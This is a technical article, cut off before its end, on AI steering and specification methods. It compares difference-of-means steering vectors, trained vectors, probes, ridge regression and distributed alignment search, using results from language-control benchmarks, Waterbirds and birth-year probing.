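# Descriptive and Optimized Specifications of the Same Target in AI Alignment

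## Descriptive and optimized specifications: definitions and background

In AI alignment, a specification is how developers give a model a target, such as a written rule, a set of examples, or a score to raise. A descriptive specification describes the target in words or summarizes examples of it. An optimized specification is the result of searching for whatever best produces a chosen outcome, usually by computer over thousands of numbers at once. The two can differ even when they have the same target. This matters for safety because people mostly check a target against descriptions and examples, while training moves a model toward whatever scores well.

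Answering in German is an easy target to start from, since a language-detection program can check the result. A developer has at least four ways to specify it:

- Write "Respond in German" after the user's question.
- Collect German and English texts, record the numbers the model computes while reading each, and add the average difference to the model's internal state as it writes. A vector that someone adds in this way is a steering vector.
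- Train a steering vector: start from arbitrary numbers and keep adjusting them until the model gives high probability to German answers.
- Leave the internal state alone and train a soft prompt, a sequence of input vectors that sits next to the question and need not correspond to any words.

The instruction and the average are descriptive. The trained vector and the soft prompt are optimized.

### Activations, directions and training

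A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer computes an output from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the position's vector, so each position carries a running sum. The running sum at a given layer is the activation, $h$. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, $h$ has $d = 4096$ entries. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a probability for every possible next token.

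Since layers add to the sum instead of replacing it, a vector inserted at one layer carries forward to all later layers. Steering relies on this when it replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar (2026) built a steering vector for German from paired English and German questions and answers. For each pair, Akar subtracted the English activation near the end of the answer from the German one, then averaged these differences over the pairs to get a difference of means.

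Steering with a single vector assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that such a claim has a definite meaning only for a particular model, location in the model, definition of the concept and dataset. "The German direction" is therefore shorthand for something like "the German direction at layer 20 of this model, as it appears in these texts".

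Training adjusts numbers, the parameters, to lower a loss, which is a single number that measures how badly the current parameters do. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss changes as that parameter grows. Gradient descent shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. When a company trains a model, the parameters are the model's billions of weights. To train a steering vector one freezes the weights and lets only the $d$ entries of $v$ change. With questions $x_i$ and German answers $y_i$, a natural loss is

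$$L(v) = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, v),$$

which falls as the steered model gives the German answers more probability. A soft prompt of 20 vectors can use the same loss with $20 \times d$ parameters.

A low loss is evidence only about what the loss measures. If no training question concerns chemistry, a vector that always produces German has the same loss as one that produces nonsense on chemistry questions and German on everything else. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the established term "underspecification" for this problem. The objective does not fully determine how the model should meet it, and two solutions that lower the loss equally are equally good by the training objective.

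### Cosine similarity and its baseline

The usual way to compare two directions $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

where $a \cdot b$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, and it ignores length. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses it to check how well an averaged vector stands for the examples behind it, by taking the cosine between the average and each single pair's own difference.

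In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.2 between two vectors is much larger than chance would usually give. If we rotate the space so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first entry of the other vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ entries sum to 1, and by symmetry each square averages $1/d$. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is $1/64$, or about 0.016, for $d = 4096$. A cosine of 0.2 is almost 13 standard deviations above the mean. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the full distribution and notes that more than 99.7% of random pairs fall within three standard deviations of the mean, here about ±0.047. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a consistent simulation, in which random low-dimensional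 subspaces of a space of about 4,000 dimensions were 88.7° apart on average.

A cosine near 0 is therefore weak evidence of anything. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* made this objection to earlier results on perpendicular concept directions, calling them trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. The researchers it criticized replied in a comment on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. They conceded that their experiments had lacked baselines, but pointed out that the chance figure assumes vectors spread equally in all directions, and that the cosines were not zero when they swapped in random concepts. Uneven spread can also make a high cosine misleading. If activations vary mostly along a few directions, two vectors computed from meaningless groupings of text can have a cosine far above 0.016. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the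 vector gives a safer baseline. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, include a control of this sort, a difference of means between two random halves of the training examples.

High cosine similarities also need a reference point. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built emotion directions in a speech model from one half of ten speakers and compared them with directions from the other half. The cosine similarity between the two anger directions was only 0.65, and between anger and surprise it was 0.60. A cosine of 0.6 between an averaged and a trained vector may therefore be about as high as two samples of the same data would give, or no higher than a neighboring concept would give.

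### Describing, telling apart and producing an effect

What separates the two kinds of specification is what their objectives count as an error. Three objectives come up again and again.

*Describing the examples.* The error is a mismatch with the data. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, write it as the average squared distance between the vector $v$ and the differences $D = h_+ - h_-$ over pairs of examples with and without the property. If $m$ is the mean of $D$, then

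$$\mathbb{E}\|D - v\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|D - m\|^2 + \|m - v\|^2,$$

and only the last term depends on $v$, so the best $v$ is $m$, the difference of means.

A probe is a simple classifier that tells examples apart, so its error is a wrong label. It has weights $w$ and a threshold, fitted so that $w \cdot h$ is high on German text and low on other text. Fel and colleagues observe that the difference of means estimates how activations move when a concept changes, provided the change follows a fixed direction and nothing else varies with it, and that a probe may pick a different direction because that direction detects the concept more accurately. The difference of means is called a pattern, and the probe a filter. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) stresses that a displacement and a detector are different kinds of object. If one coordinate of every activation is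 multiplied by ten, the corresponding entry of a displacement also grows tenfold, but a detector needs a tenth of its former weight there to give the same reading.

When a specification is meant to produce an effect, an error is an output that differs from the one wanted, as in the loss for the trained German vector above. Computing this error requires running the model with the specification in place.

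Lee and colleagues trace three similar definitions to a 2024 paper by Park, Choe and Veitch. In the first, all the example pairs for a concept share a subspace; in the second, a probe can measure the concept; in the third, adding a vector can change it. Park, Choe and Veitch proved that the three coincide under a suitable way of measuring angles, but only for a model's last layer. Steering usually happens in the middle layers, which the proof doesn't cover.

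A specification is descriptive if its objective is to resemble the examples or the developer's account of the target, and optimized if its objective is to succeed at a task, such as sorting texts or getting a model to answer in German. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling a model's output language, allows the two kinds to be compared on German. It poses 70 questions in each of 32 languages and combines the share of answers in the target language with a judge model's relevance grade into a score out of 100.

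| Specification of "answer in German" | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, in English | 70.6 | 98.5 |
| Instruction, in German | 56.6 | 99.1 |
| Difference of means | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| Probe direction as steering vector | 83.4 | 13.7 |

On Llama, the English instruction does worse than the average because the model often doesn't follow it. Only 56% of the answers were in German, compared with 97% for the average. Aya, a model built for many languages, almost always follows the instruction. So even the ranking of the two descriptive specifications depends on the model, and the size of a gap is specific to a pair of specifications and a model.

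An average is itself an optimum, as the identity above shows, and gradient descent on that squared loss would arrive at the same vector. Using gradient descent therefore doesn't distinguish an optimized specification from a descriptive one. Yang and colleagues draw a similar line when they sort steering methods into "optimization-free" and "directly optimized", with probes among the latter. Their division is reasonable for a benchmark but unsuitable here. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which steers a network's representation of particle resonances, points out that the difference of means also maximizes the squared gap between the two class means along a unit-length direction. The paper warns that such a vector optimizes only the mean response, so large responses from single pairs can cancel out.

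The opposite case is linear discriminant analysis, which computes a separating direction by formula from the classes' means and spread, without gradient descent. In *CLaS-Bench* it still performs like the probe or worse, which suggests that gradient descent does not explain why the probe trails the average. Over all 32 languages on Llama, the average scores 84.5, the probe 48.6 and discriminant analysis 23.6; on Aya the scores are 83.1, 15.0 and 11.1. However, the averages drew on far more text, which may account for some of the difference. Describing the data does not guarantee success either. Steering along the directions in which a language's activations vary most scores 15.1 on Llama, presumably because the directions in which activations vary within German are not the ones that distinguish German from other languages.

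Reward models, which score a language model's responses, are also descriptive specifications, even though gradient descent produces them. Their loss resembles a probe's in that it measures how often the reward model picks the response that people preferred. But matching those choices is the reward model's purpose, and its loss doesn't depend on what the policy, the model later trained on its scores, will write. For the policy, the reward model serves as a description of people's preferences, and the optimization happens when the policy is trained to get high scores.

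Many specifications are partly descriptive and partly optimized. *CLaS-Bench* computes the direction of its German vector from averages but chooses the layer and strength by testing several and keeping the best-scoring ones. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) computes language vectors from averages and either applies them directly or trains a function to combine them. A developer who tries fifty wordings of "Respond in German" and keeps the most effective one has also run a small search.

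### Four kinds of divergence

Two specifications of the same target can differ in their parameters, their effect on ordinary inputs, their side effects and behavior on unfamiliar inputs, or how they respond to further optimization. A difference of one kind is poor evidence for a difference of another kind.

Two specifications can differ in their parameters, either because their vectors point in different directions or because they are not comparable objects at all. This difference may not affect behavior. If the later layers ignore a direction $u$, then $v$ and $v + u$ steer identically, however low their cosine similarity. In Akar's thesis, adding the averaged German vector to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, made 27 of 30 answers German, and a soft prompt trained to imitate the activations that vector causes made 28 German.

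Identical parameters in the same model guarantee identical effects on ordinary inputs, but high cosine similarity between two vectors does not. Im and Li illustrate this with constructed data in which adding one vector to any negative example gives exactly its positive partner. A classifier recovers nearly the right direction, but its vector is much too short. The two vectors would have a cosine similarity close to 1 but steer the model with very different strength.

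**Side effects and unfamiliar inputs.** Testing only the target behavior would have missed nearly all the differences Yang and colleagues found between a fixed one-line instruction and a trained steering vector. They scored each steered answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed a concept, and separately for fluency. On Gemma-2-2B, the instruction raised the concept score by 0.77 and the vector by 0.71, but the instruction lowered fluency by 0.02 points and the vector by 0.35. With questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish instead of English, both still raised the concept score (by 0.87 and 0.68), but the vector's fluency loss grew to 0.52 while the instruction's stayed near zero.

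Two specifications can start out identical and diverge only once a model trains against them. Fel and colleagues trained an image model to tell land birds from water birds on photographs where the background always matched the bird, and penalized it for relying on the background. They specified "background" as the difference of means between pictures of the same birds on water and on land. In one version they kept this direction fixed, and in another they recomputed it from the same pictures at regular intervals. Both versions begin with the same vector. During training, the model came to encode the background along a new direction, which the fixed penalty missed but a recomputed one could track. When they recomputed the direction every 50 steps, which was often enough to keep up with the model, accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from about 85% to 95%. Since both versions compute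 the vector the same way, the gap comes from training against a fixed description. A reward model is under the same pressure when a policy trains on its scores for too long, and researchers call the resulting failure overoptimization.

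## The difference of means and the trained classifier

Suppose a developer has recorded activations from equal numbers of German and English texts and wants a single direction for "German". The developer can fit a linear model that predicts the activation from the language, which gives a direction called the pattern, or one that predicts the language from the activation, which gives the filter. The two directions usually differ, even though both models minimize squared error on the same examples.

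Let $T = +1$ for the German texts and $T = -1$ for the English ones. Let $\Delta$ be the difference of means and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of all the activations, German and English together. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each entry of $h$, and the other cells show how strongly each pair of entries varies together.

To predict the activation from the label, we regress each entry of $h$ on $T$ separately. The slope is the entry's covariance with $T$ divided by the variance of $T$, which is 1 here. With groups of equal size, $\mathrm{Cov}(h, T) = \Delta/2$, so the pattern is

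$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta.$$

To predict the label, we need one weight vector $w$ that uses all the entries at once. With $h$ and $T$ measured from their averages, the error is $\mathbb{E}(w \cdot h - T)^2$, and its gradient is zero when $\Sigma w = \mathrm{Cov}(h, T)$. The filter is therefore

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta.$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes the filter depend on how activations vary for reasons unrelated to language. It shrinks the weight on directions where that variation is large. It can also put weight on an entry that carries no information about language, if its noise is correlated with the noise in an entry that does.

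The two directions coincide when $\Delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, meaning that $\Sigma$ scales $\Delta$ without changing its direction. Fel and colleagues give a stricter condition, that activations vary equally in all directions, which makes the pattern and filter agree for every $\Delta$. There is no reason to expect real activations to meet either condition.

The covariance within the groups, $B$, gives the same filter direction as $\Sigma$, because the two matrices differ only by $\tfrac{1}{4}\Delta\Delta^\top$. The least-squares filter therefore has the same direction that linear discriminant analysis computes. In *CLaS-Bench*, linear discriminant analysis steered output language much less well than the average. Logistic regression, the usual choice for probes, also converges to this direction if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance.

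### A two-dimensional example

Let activations have two entries, with group means $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, so that $\Delta = (2, 0)$. Within each group, both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Then

$$B^{-1}\Delta = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is 42° away from $\Delta$, a cosine similarity of 0.74. The second entry has the same mean in both groups and is useless by itself. But it contains most of the noise that blurs the first entry, and subtracting it removes that noise.

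| Measured along a unit-length direction | Pattern (1, 0) | Filter (1, −0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between group means | 2.00 | 1.49 |
| Standard deviation within a group | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Examples sorted correctly, if normally distributed | 84% | 99% |
| Squared correlation with the label | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Total variance | 2.00 | 0.66 |

The filter separates the groups far better, even though the gap along it is smaller, but it has a drawback as a steering vector. Adding $\Delta$ to a negative example moves it by the full distance between the groups. The vector along the filter that raises the classifier's reading by the same amount is only $(1.1, -1.0)$. It moves the first entry a little over half as far and also shifts the second entry, which had nothing to do with the concept. If the model's later layers use only the first entry, they receive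 about half the intended change, even though the classifier's reading rises by the full amount.

### From brain recordings to concept vectors

The terms "pattern" and "filter" come to AI from neuroscience. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, objected to reading a classifier's large weights as a map of where brain activity occurs. A filter suits a brain–computer interface for a paralyzed patient, which only has to decode the patient's intention accurately. But a surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where the activity is, and a filter can point to the wrong tissue.

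In the simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, with weights $(1, -1)$, so both sensors get weights of the same size even though only one records the brain signal. In another constructed case, the sensor without the brain signal gets twice the weight of the other. The two sensors correlate with the label at 0.04 and 0.83 on their own, and their weighted combination correlates at 0.92.

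Haufe and colleagues also proved that every linear filter has a unique corresponding pattern. For a single direction, the pattern is $a \propto \Sigma w$. In the two-dimensional example, $\Sigma w = (1.19, 0)$, which points along $\Delta$ again. Someone who has a trained probe and the activations it was fitted on can therefore recover the displacement without using the labels again.

A pattern shows what changes with the label, which is less than showing what the model uses. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) sets out which causal conclusions each kind of model allows. When the experimenter controls the stimulus, a measurement that differs between conditions must be an effect of the stimulus. A filter does not show whether a measurement is an effect. If the stimulus and an unrelated process $X_2$ both affect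 $X_1$, then $X_2$ helps to decode the stimulus without being an effect of it. If the stimulus affects $X_1$, which in turn affects $X_2$, a classifier with access to $X_1$ can ignore $X_2$, although $X_2$ is an effect of the stimulus.

When pairs of texts differ only in language, a developer is in roughly the experimenter's position, so $\Delta$ measures how German changes the activations at that layer. Finding out whether later layers respond to that change requires an intervention.

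*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) applies the distinction to concept activation vectors, which are directions that represent a concept inside an image network. Researchers usually take them from a linear classifier. Pahde and colleagues added artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness on X-rays of hands, so that they had each image with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the difference of means was closer than the classifier's direction to the true change in activations, but the classifier separated the images better. The difference of means was nearly guaranteed to be closer, because averaging the true changes over the images gives a difference of means.

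Their correction experiments are more informative. They trained a network on images of skin lesions in which only the melanomas had a timestamp, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on sensitivity along the concept vector. They used an attribution method to estimate the timestamp's share of the evidence behind the diagnosis. In VGG16, an older image network, this share fell from 0.62 to 0.26 when the concept vector was the pattern, but only to between 0.54 and 0.60 when the vector came from any of four kinds of classifier.

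The pattern did not always do better. In ResNet18, another standard network, it raised accuracy on lesion images with timestamps from 54% to 73%, compared with 60% for the best classifier. But it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%, while the classifiers kept it at 82% or more. On the hand X-rays, logistic regression reached 74% in the same network, compared with 67% for the pattern. Pahde and colleagues suspect that other useful signals were correlated with the brightness direction. They still recommend filters for applications that only need to detect a concept.

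### Continuum regression and the Waterbirds test

Pattern and filter are two points in a larger family. For a unit-length direction $v$, let $R^2(v)$ be the squared correlation between $v \cdot h$ and the label, which measures how well the direction predicts the label, and let $V(v)$ be the variance of $v \cdot h$. The gap between the group means along $v$ satisfies

$$(v \cdot \Delta)^2 = 4\,R^2(v)\,V(v).$$

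The filter maximizes $R^2$ alone. The difference of means maximizes the gap, and so the product of predictivity and variance. In the table above, that product is 1.00 for the pattern and 0.55 for the filter. Continuum regression, a method that statisticians introduced in 1990, makes the weight on variance adjustable by maximizing

$$J_\gamma(v) = R^2(v)\,V(v)^\gamma.$$

This gives the filter at $\gamma = 0$ and the difference of means at $\gamma = 1$. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, it approaches the first principal component, which is the direction of greatest variance regardless of the labels. In the two-dimensional example, the best direction starts 42° to one side of $\Delta$, reaches $\Delta$ at $\gamma = 1$ and ends up 30° to the other side.

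Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used this family to find out which direction best specifies something a model should not rely on. Their test case was again the land and water birds, from the Waterbirds dataset. Most backgrounds match the bird in the usual version, but in theirs all 2,066 training images do, so the background predicts the label as well as the bird does. The test images show each type of bird on both backgrounds. The score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background. Ordinary training of the whole network gave 51.6%.

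For the comparison of directions, they froze DINOv2, an image model from Meta, and trained only a readout that predicts the type of bird from its activations. They penalized the readout for using a chosen direction $v$. To compute the penalty, they multiplied the rate at which the score changes along $v$ by the activation's coordinate along $v$, squared the product, and took the average.

For a linear readout with weights $r$, the penalty is zero when $r \cdot v = 0$. If $v$ is the pattern, this is the right condition, because swapping the background moves the activation by $\Delta$ and so changes the score by $r \cdot \Delta = 0$. If $v$ is the filter, the penalty can be zero while the score still depends on the background. In the two-dimensional example, $r = (0.9, 1)$ is perpendicular to the filter, but its score changes by 1.8 when the concept changes.

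When the difference of means was computed from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, all seven variants of the penalty reached a worst-group accuracy above 95% with a linear readout and above 94% with a small neural network.

Fel and colleagues then varied $\gamma$. At the filter end, accuracy was only about 61% for the linear readout and 63% for the nonlinear one, lower than with a logistic probe. Accuracy rose quickly with $\gamma$, stayed level for $\gamma$ between 1 and 2, and fell as the direction turned toward the principal component. The nonlinear readout did best near $\gamma = 1.5$, about 1.5 points above its accuracy with the difference of means. Many directions therefore work about equally well here, and the difference of means is the one with a simple formula.

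Sampling error may account for part of the poor result at the filter end. The directions came from a validation set of 512 images, and the activations have 384 entries. The inverse of a covariance matrix that large is unreliable when estimated from so few images, so the measured filter may have been inaccurate.

### Removing a concept

Erasing a concept from activations also calls for the pattern. If we project the filter out of the two-dimensional example, so that every activation has a zero coordinate along $(1, -0.9)$, the original classifier stops working. But the groups are still almost one standard deviation apart along the remaining direction, and a new classifier can use that difference. Projecting out $\Delta$ instead gives both groups the same mean.

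Equal means are what matters for linear classifiers. Nora Belrose of the AI research group EleutherAI summarizes the result in a 2023 blog post, EleutherAI's *diff in means*: to remove all linearly available information about a two-class concept, it is both necessary and sufficient to neutralize the difference-of-means direction. The method built on this result is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, which makes the smallest edit that achieves it. With $\bar h$ the average activation and $w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, the edit is

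$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \bar h)}{w \cdot \Delta}\,\Delta.$$

The filter estimates how much of the concept an activation contains, and LEACE subtracts that amount in the direction of the pattern. If each example's label is known, no estimate is needed, and the formula in EleutherAI's *oracle leace* amounts to shifting each group along $\Delta$ until the group means are equal. The announcement, *Ever wanted to mindwipe an LLM?*, says this closed formula is orders of magnitude faster than earlier erasure methods, which search by gradient descent. Here a description of the data solves the optimization problem exactly, because the objective, preventing any linear classifier from detecting the concept, depends only on the group means.

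The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. When Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at the ninth layer of a DINOv2 that was still training, a refitted linear probe's score dropped to 0.59 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Linear probes recovered within the next two layers. After LEACE, the groups' activations had equal means but differently shaped distributions, and the following layers turned that difference in shape back into a difference of means.

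### Probes that read a variable but do not change it

The Waterbirds test compares directions by what a readout learns to ignore. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compare them by what happens when someone moves the activation along them. They fitted three kinds of direction to the same activations and the same target:

- An ordinary least-squares probe, which is the filter.
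- A ridge probe, which minimizes the same error plus $\lambda\|w\|^2$, a penalty that keeps the weights small.
- A direction from distributed alignment search (DAS), which gradient descent trains on the outcomes of interventions.

DAS works with pairs of inputs, a base and a source. It runs the model on both and replaces the base activation's coordinate along a unit vector $v$ with the source's:

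$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

The model then continues its computation from $h'$. If $v$ carries the variable of interest, the output should change to the one expected for the source's value of that variable. DAS measures the difference between the actual and expected outputs and adjusts $v$ to reduce it. By the definitions used so far, a DAS direction is an optimized specification of an effect, while the probes are trained only to predict the target.

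One of the two testbeds is a small four-layer transformer that has learned to predict sequences from a random process with three hidden states. To predict well, a network has to track how probable each hidden state is given the sequence so far. These probabilities and the correct prediction for any set of them can be calculated exactly, so the correct result of every intervention is known. The data include all sequences of up to eight symbols, so they contain no sampling error. Because the target has several parts, the probes and DAS each find a plane instead of a single direction. To test the probes, Emneby and colleagues moved the activation from three starting points to 496 different target sets of probabilities and compared the network's predictions with the correct ones.

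The other testbed is the birth year of famous people in Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta. Each prompt is a name followed by "was born in 19", and the model's probabilities for the next digit give an expected decade between 0 and 9. The probes read the layer 8 activation at the end of the name, across 8,000 prompts. An intervention replaces the coordinate of, say, a person born in the 1920s with that of a source person born in the 1980s. The error is the squared distance between the resulting decade and the source's.

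| Model and direction | Error in reading the target | Error after intervention | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, selected ridge | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
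| Llama-2-7B, selected ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both models, the least-squares probe reads the target most accurately but changes the output least. On Llama, its intervention error is 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The table shows the ridge probes with the $\lambda$ that gave the lowest intervention error. They read the target less accurately than the least-squares probe but steer almost as well as DAS.

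As expected, DAS does well on the loss it was trained on. The ridge probes are more informative because their weights come from predicting the target, and intervention data was used only to choose among about a dozen values of $\lambda$. On Llama, the selected probe has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the DAS direction, compared with 0.09 for the least-squares probe.

The explanation is in how least squares treats directions with little variance. Along the principal directions of the data, activations are uncorrelated, so the fit splits into one small regression per direction. The weight on a direction with variance $\sigma_v^2$ and covariance $c_v$ with the target is

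$$w_v = \frac{c_v}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda = 0$ gives least squares. In a finite sample, even a direction unrelated to the target has some covariance with it by chance, typically $\sigma_v \sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the target's standard deviation. Dividing by $\sigma_v^2$ leaves a least-squares weight of about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_v\sqrt{n})$, which grows without bound as $\sigma_v$ shrinks.

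Suppose the target has variance 1 across the 8,000 prompts. A meaningless direction has standard deviation 0.01, and a meaningful one has standard deviation 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target. Least squares gives the meaningless direction a typical weight of 1.1 and the meaningful one a weight of 0.25. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the value that worked best on Llama, the weights fall to 0.0001 and 0.19.

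Testing the probe on new data does not always reveal the problem. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the Llama prompts, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 on the training prompts to 0.38 on the new ones, while the ridge probe's stayed at about 0.28. On the small transformer, the least-squares probe was still ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on held-out sequences, but steering with it had no effect. Over 90% of its squared weight was on a single direction with a standard deviation of about a billionth. That direction's tiny covariance with the target cannot be due to chance, because the data are exhaustive, and Emneby and colleagues leave its source open.

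They also checked whether directions that have no effect individually might have one in combination. On Llama, DAS searched among the 100 principal directions with the most least-squares weight, which hold about a third of the total weight, and found no combination that changed the output.

**From ridge to the average.** As $\lambda$ grows, the variance in the denominator stops mattering and the weights become proportional to $c_v$. The ridge direction therefore approaches the direction of covariance with the target, which for two balanced classes is the difference of means. Continuum regression with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives the same directions as a ridge probe. Setting the derivative of $J_\gamma$ to zero shows that the best direction has the form $(\Sigma + \kappa I)^{-1}\Delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\kappa$ rises from zero to infinity as $\gamma$ goes from 0 to 1.

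The best amount of regularization differed between Waterbirds and Llama. On Waterbirds, the difference of means was about as good as anything. On Llama, the ridge probe turned toward the DAS direction as $\lambda$ grew and then away from it again, and its intervention error rose. A likely reason is that averages are noisy too. The chance covariance $\sigma_v\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$ is largest in the directions with the most variance, and the top principal direction of the Llama activations has a variance of 25,570. With 8,000 prompts, its chance covariance with birth year is about 1.8, larger than the true covariance of the meaningful direction in the example above. Sampling noise therefore shifts the filter toward low-variance directions and the average toward high-variance ones, so an intermediate amount of regularization can work better than either. Emneby and colleagues did not test a difference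 of means directly.

The evidence has other limits, most of which Emneby and colleagues state. It covers one language model and one numerical target, and the theory is for regression, whereas most probes are logistic classifiers. The proof shows why least squares fails, but not that ridge finds what the network uses. Even the best control is partial, reducing the typical miss on Llama, after taking square roots, from 3.7 decades to 2.5. DAS can also mislead as a reference, because a trained direction can work through pathways the network doesn't normally use. To limit that risk, they inserted only coordinate values that real prompts produce.

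Logistic probes show the same symptom. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, trained them on six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, at eight checkpoints saved during training. The probes read the target almost perfectly from the earliest checkpoint on. Steering along the probe direction had no more effect than steering along random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, and it made the answers worse in four of the other five. Xun did not try a difference of means at the same layers. The probe direction may have been the wrong one, or the models may not have been using the target at those layers.

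### Is the difference of means the safest choice?

Belrose's EleutherAI post also gives the main theoretical argument for steering with the average. Suppose later layers extract a concept from the activation through a linear function $\beta \cdot h + b$, and we don't know $\beta$. Our labels may be noisy, or the model's concept may only be correlated with ours. The argument's only assumption about this function is that it predicts our labels better than a constant would, under any of the usual classification losses.

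Every such readout has $\beta \cdot \Delta > 0$. If $\beta \cdot \Delta \le 0$, the readout is on average no higher for positive examples than for negative ones. Replacing each reading with the average of its group cannot increase the loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both group averages with the overall average cannot increase it either, because this can only raise the readings of the positive examples and lower those of the negative ones. The result is a constant that does at least as well as the readout, which contradicts the assumption.

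Adding $\Delta$ therefore raises every readout that meets the assumption. No other direction does this, so the difference of means is worst-case optimal in this sense. If $u$ is not parallel to $\Delta$, some readout $\beta$ has $\beta \cdot \Delta > 0$ and $\beta \cdot u < 0$, and at a suitable scale this readout predicts the labels better than a constant. In the two-dimensional example, a readout with weights $(1, 2)$ classifies about 63% of examples correctly, and steering along the filter lowers its value.

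The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect. The effect can be arbitrarily small, because an acceptable readout can have an arbitrarily small component along $\Delta$. The guarantee also applies to every readout that predicts the labels, including readouts for unwanted concepts correlated with them. If the German texts in the sample are more formal than the English ones, adding $\Delta$ is guaranteed to raise a formality readout as well as a German one.

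Steering along the pattern protects against the worst readout, but it has less effect than steering along the filter when the actual readout is good. If later layers use the best classifier, $\beta = (1, -0.9)$ in the example, a unit step along the filter raises the readout by 1.35, while a unit step along the pattern raises it by only 1. Belrose notes that the problem is trivial once $\beta$ is known, since the most effective direction is $\beta$ itself. A network trained on trillions of words has presumably learned to decode its own activations better than a classifier with 63% accuracy, so the worst case is probably far from the typical one.

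Researchers sometimes cite the argument for more than it proves. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, restate the proof to justify steering models that process images, and call the difference of means "the theoretically optimal strategy" when the model's true parameters are unknown. They computed each vector the same way, from 100 image pairs, whatever the kind of concept. At the best layer, the vectors made the models mention the target in 75% of cases on average for emotions, 59% for physical objects and 25% for abstract concepts such as justice. The worst-case argument does not predict the size of a vector's effect, so it cannot account for these differences.

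The six models they steered also have public weights, so the argument's assumption that the readout is unknown does not hold for them. Anyone with the weights can compute the gradient of an output with respect to the activation, and for small changes that gradient is $\beta$. The gradient varies between inputs because the later layers are not linear, and it can be inaccurate for large steps. Training a steering vector uses these gradients directly and averages over many inputs, so the trained vector can draw on information about the model that the difference of means does not use.

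## Averaged and trained steering vectors

Training uses the model's gradients and averaging doesn't, so the two methods can produce different vectors for the same target. In several experiments, the vectors are nearly perpendicular, yet they often change the model's behavior by about the same amount.

### The two algorithms

An averaged steering vector is the difference between the mean activations for two sets of examples, with activations recorded at one layer and either taken at a fixed position or averaged over the response.

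Training a steering vector takes more steps:

1. Choose a layer, some questions $x_i$ and a target completion $y_i$ for each. Start with a short random vector $v$.
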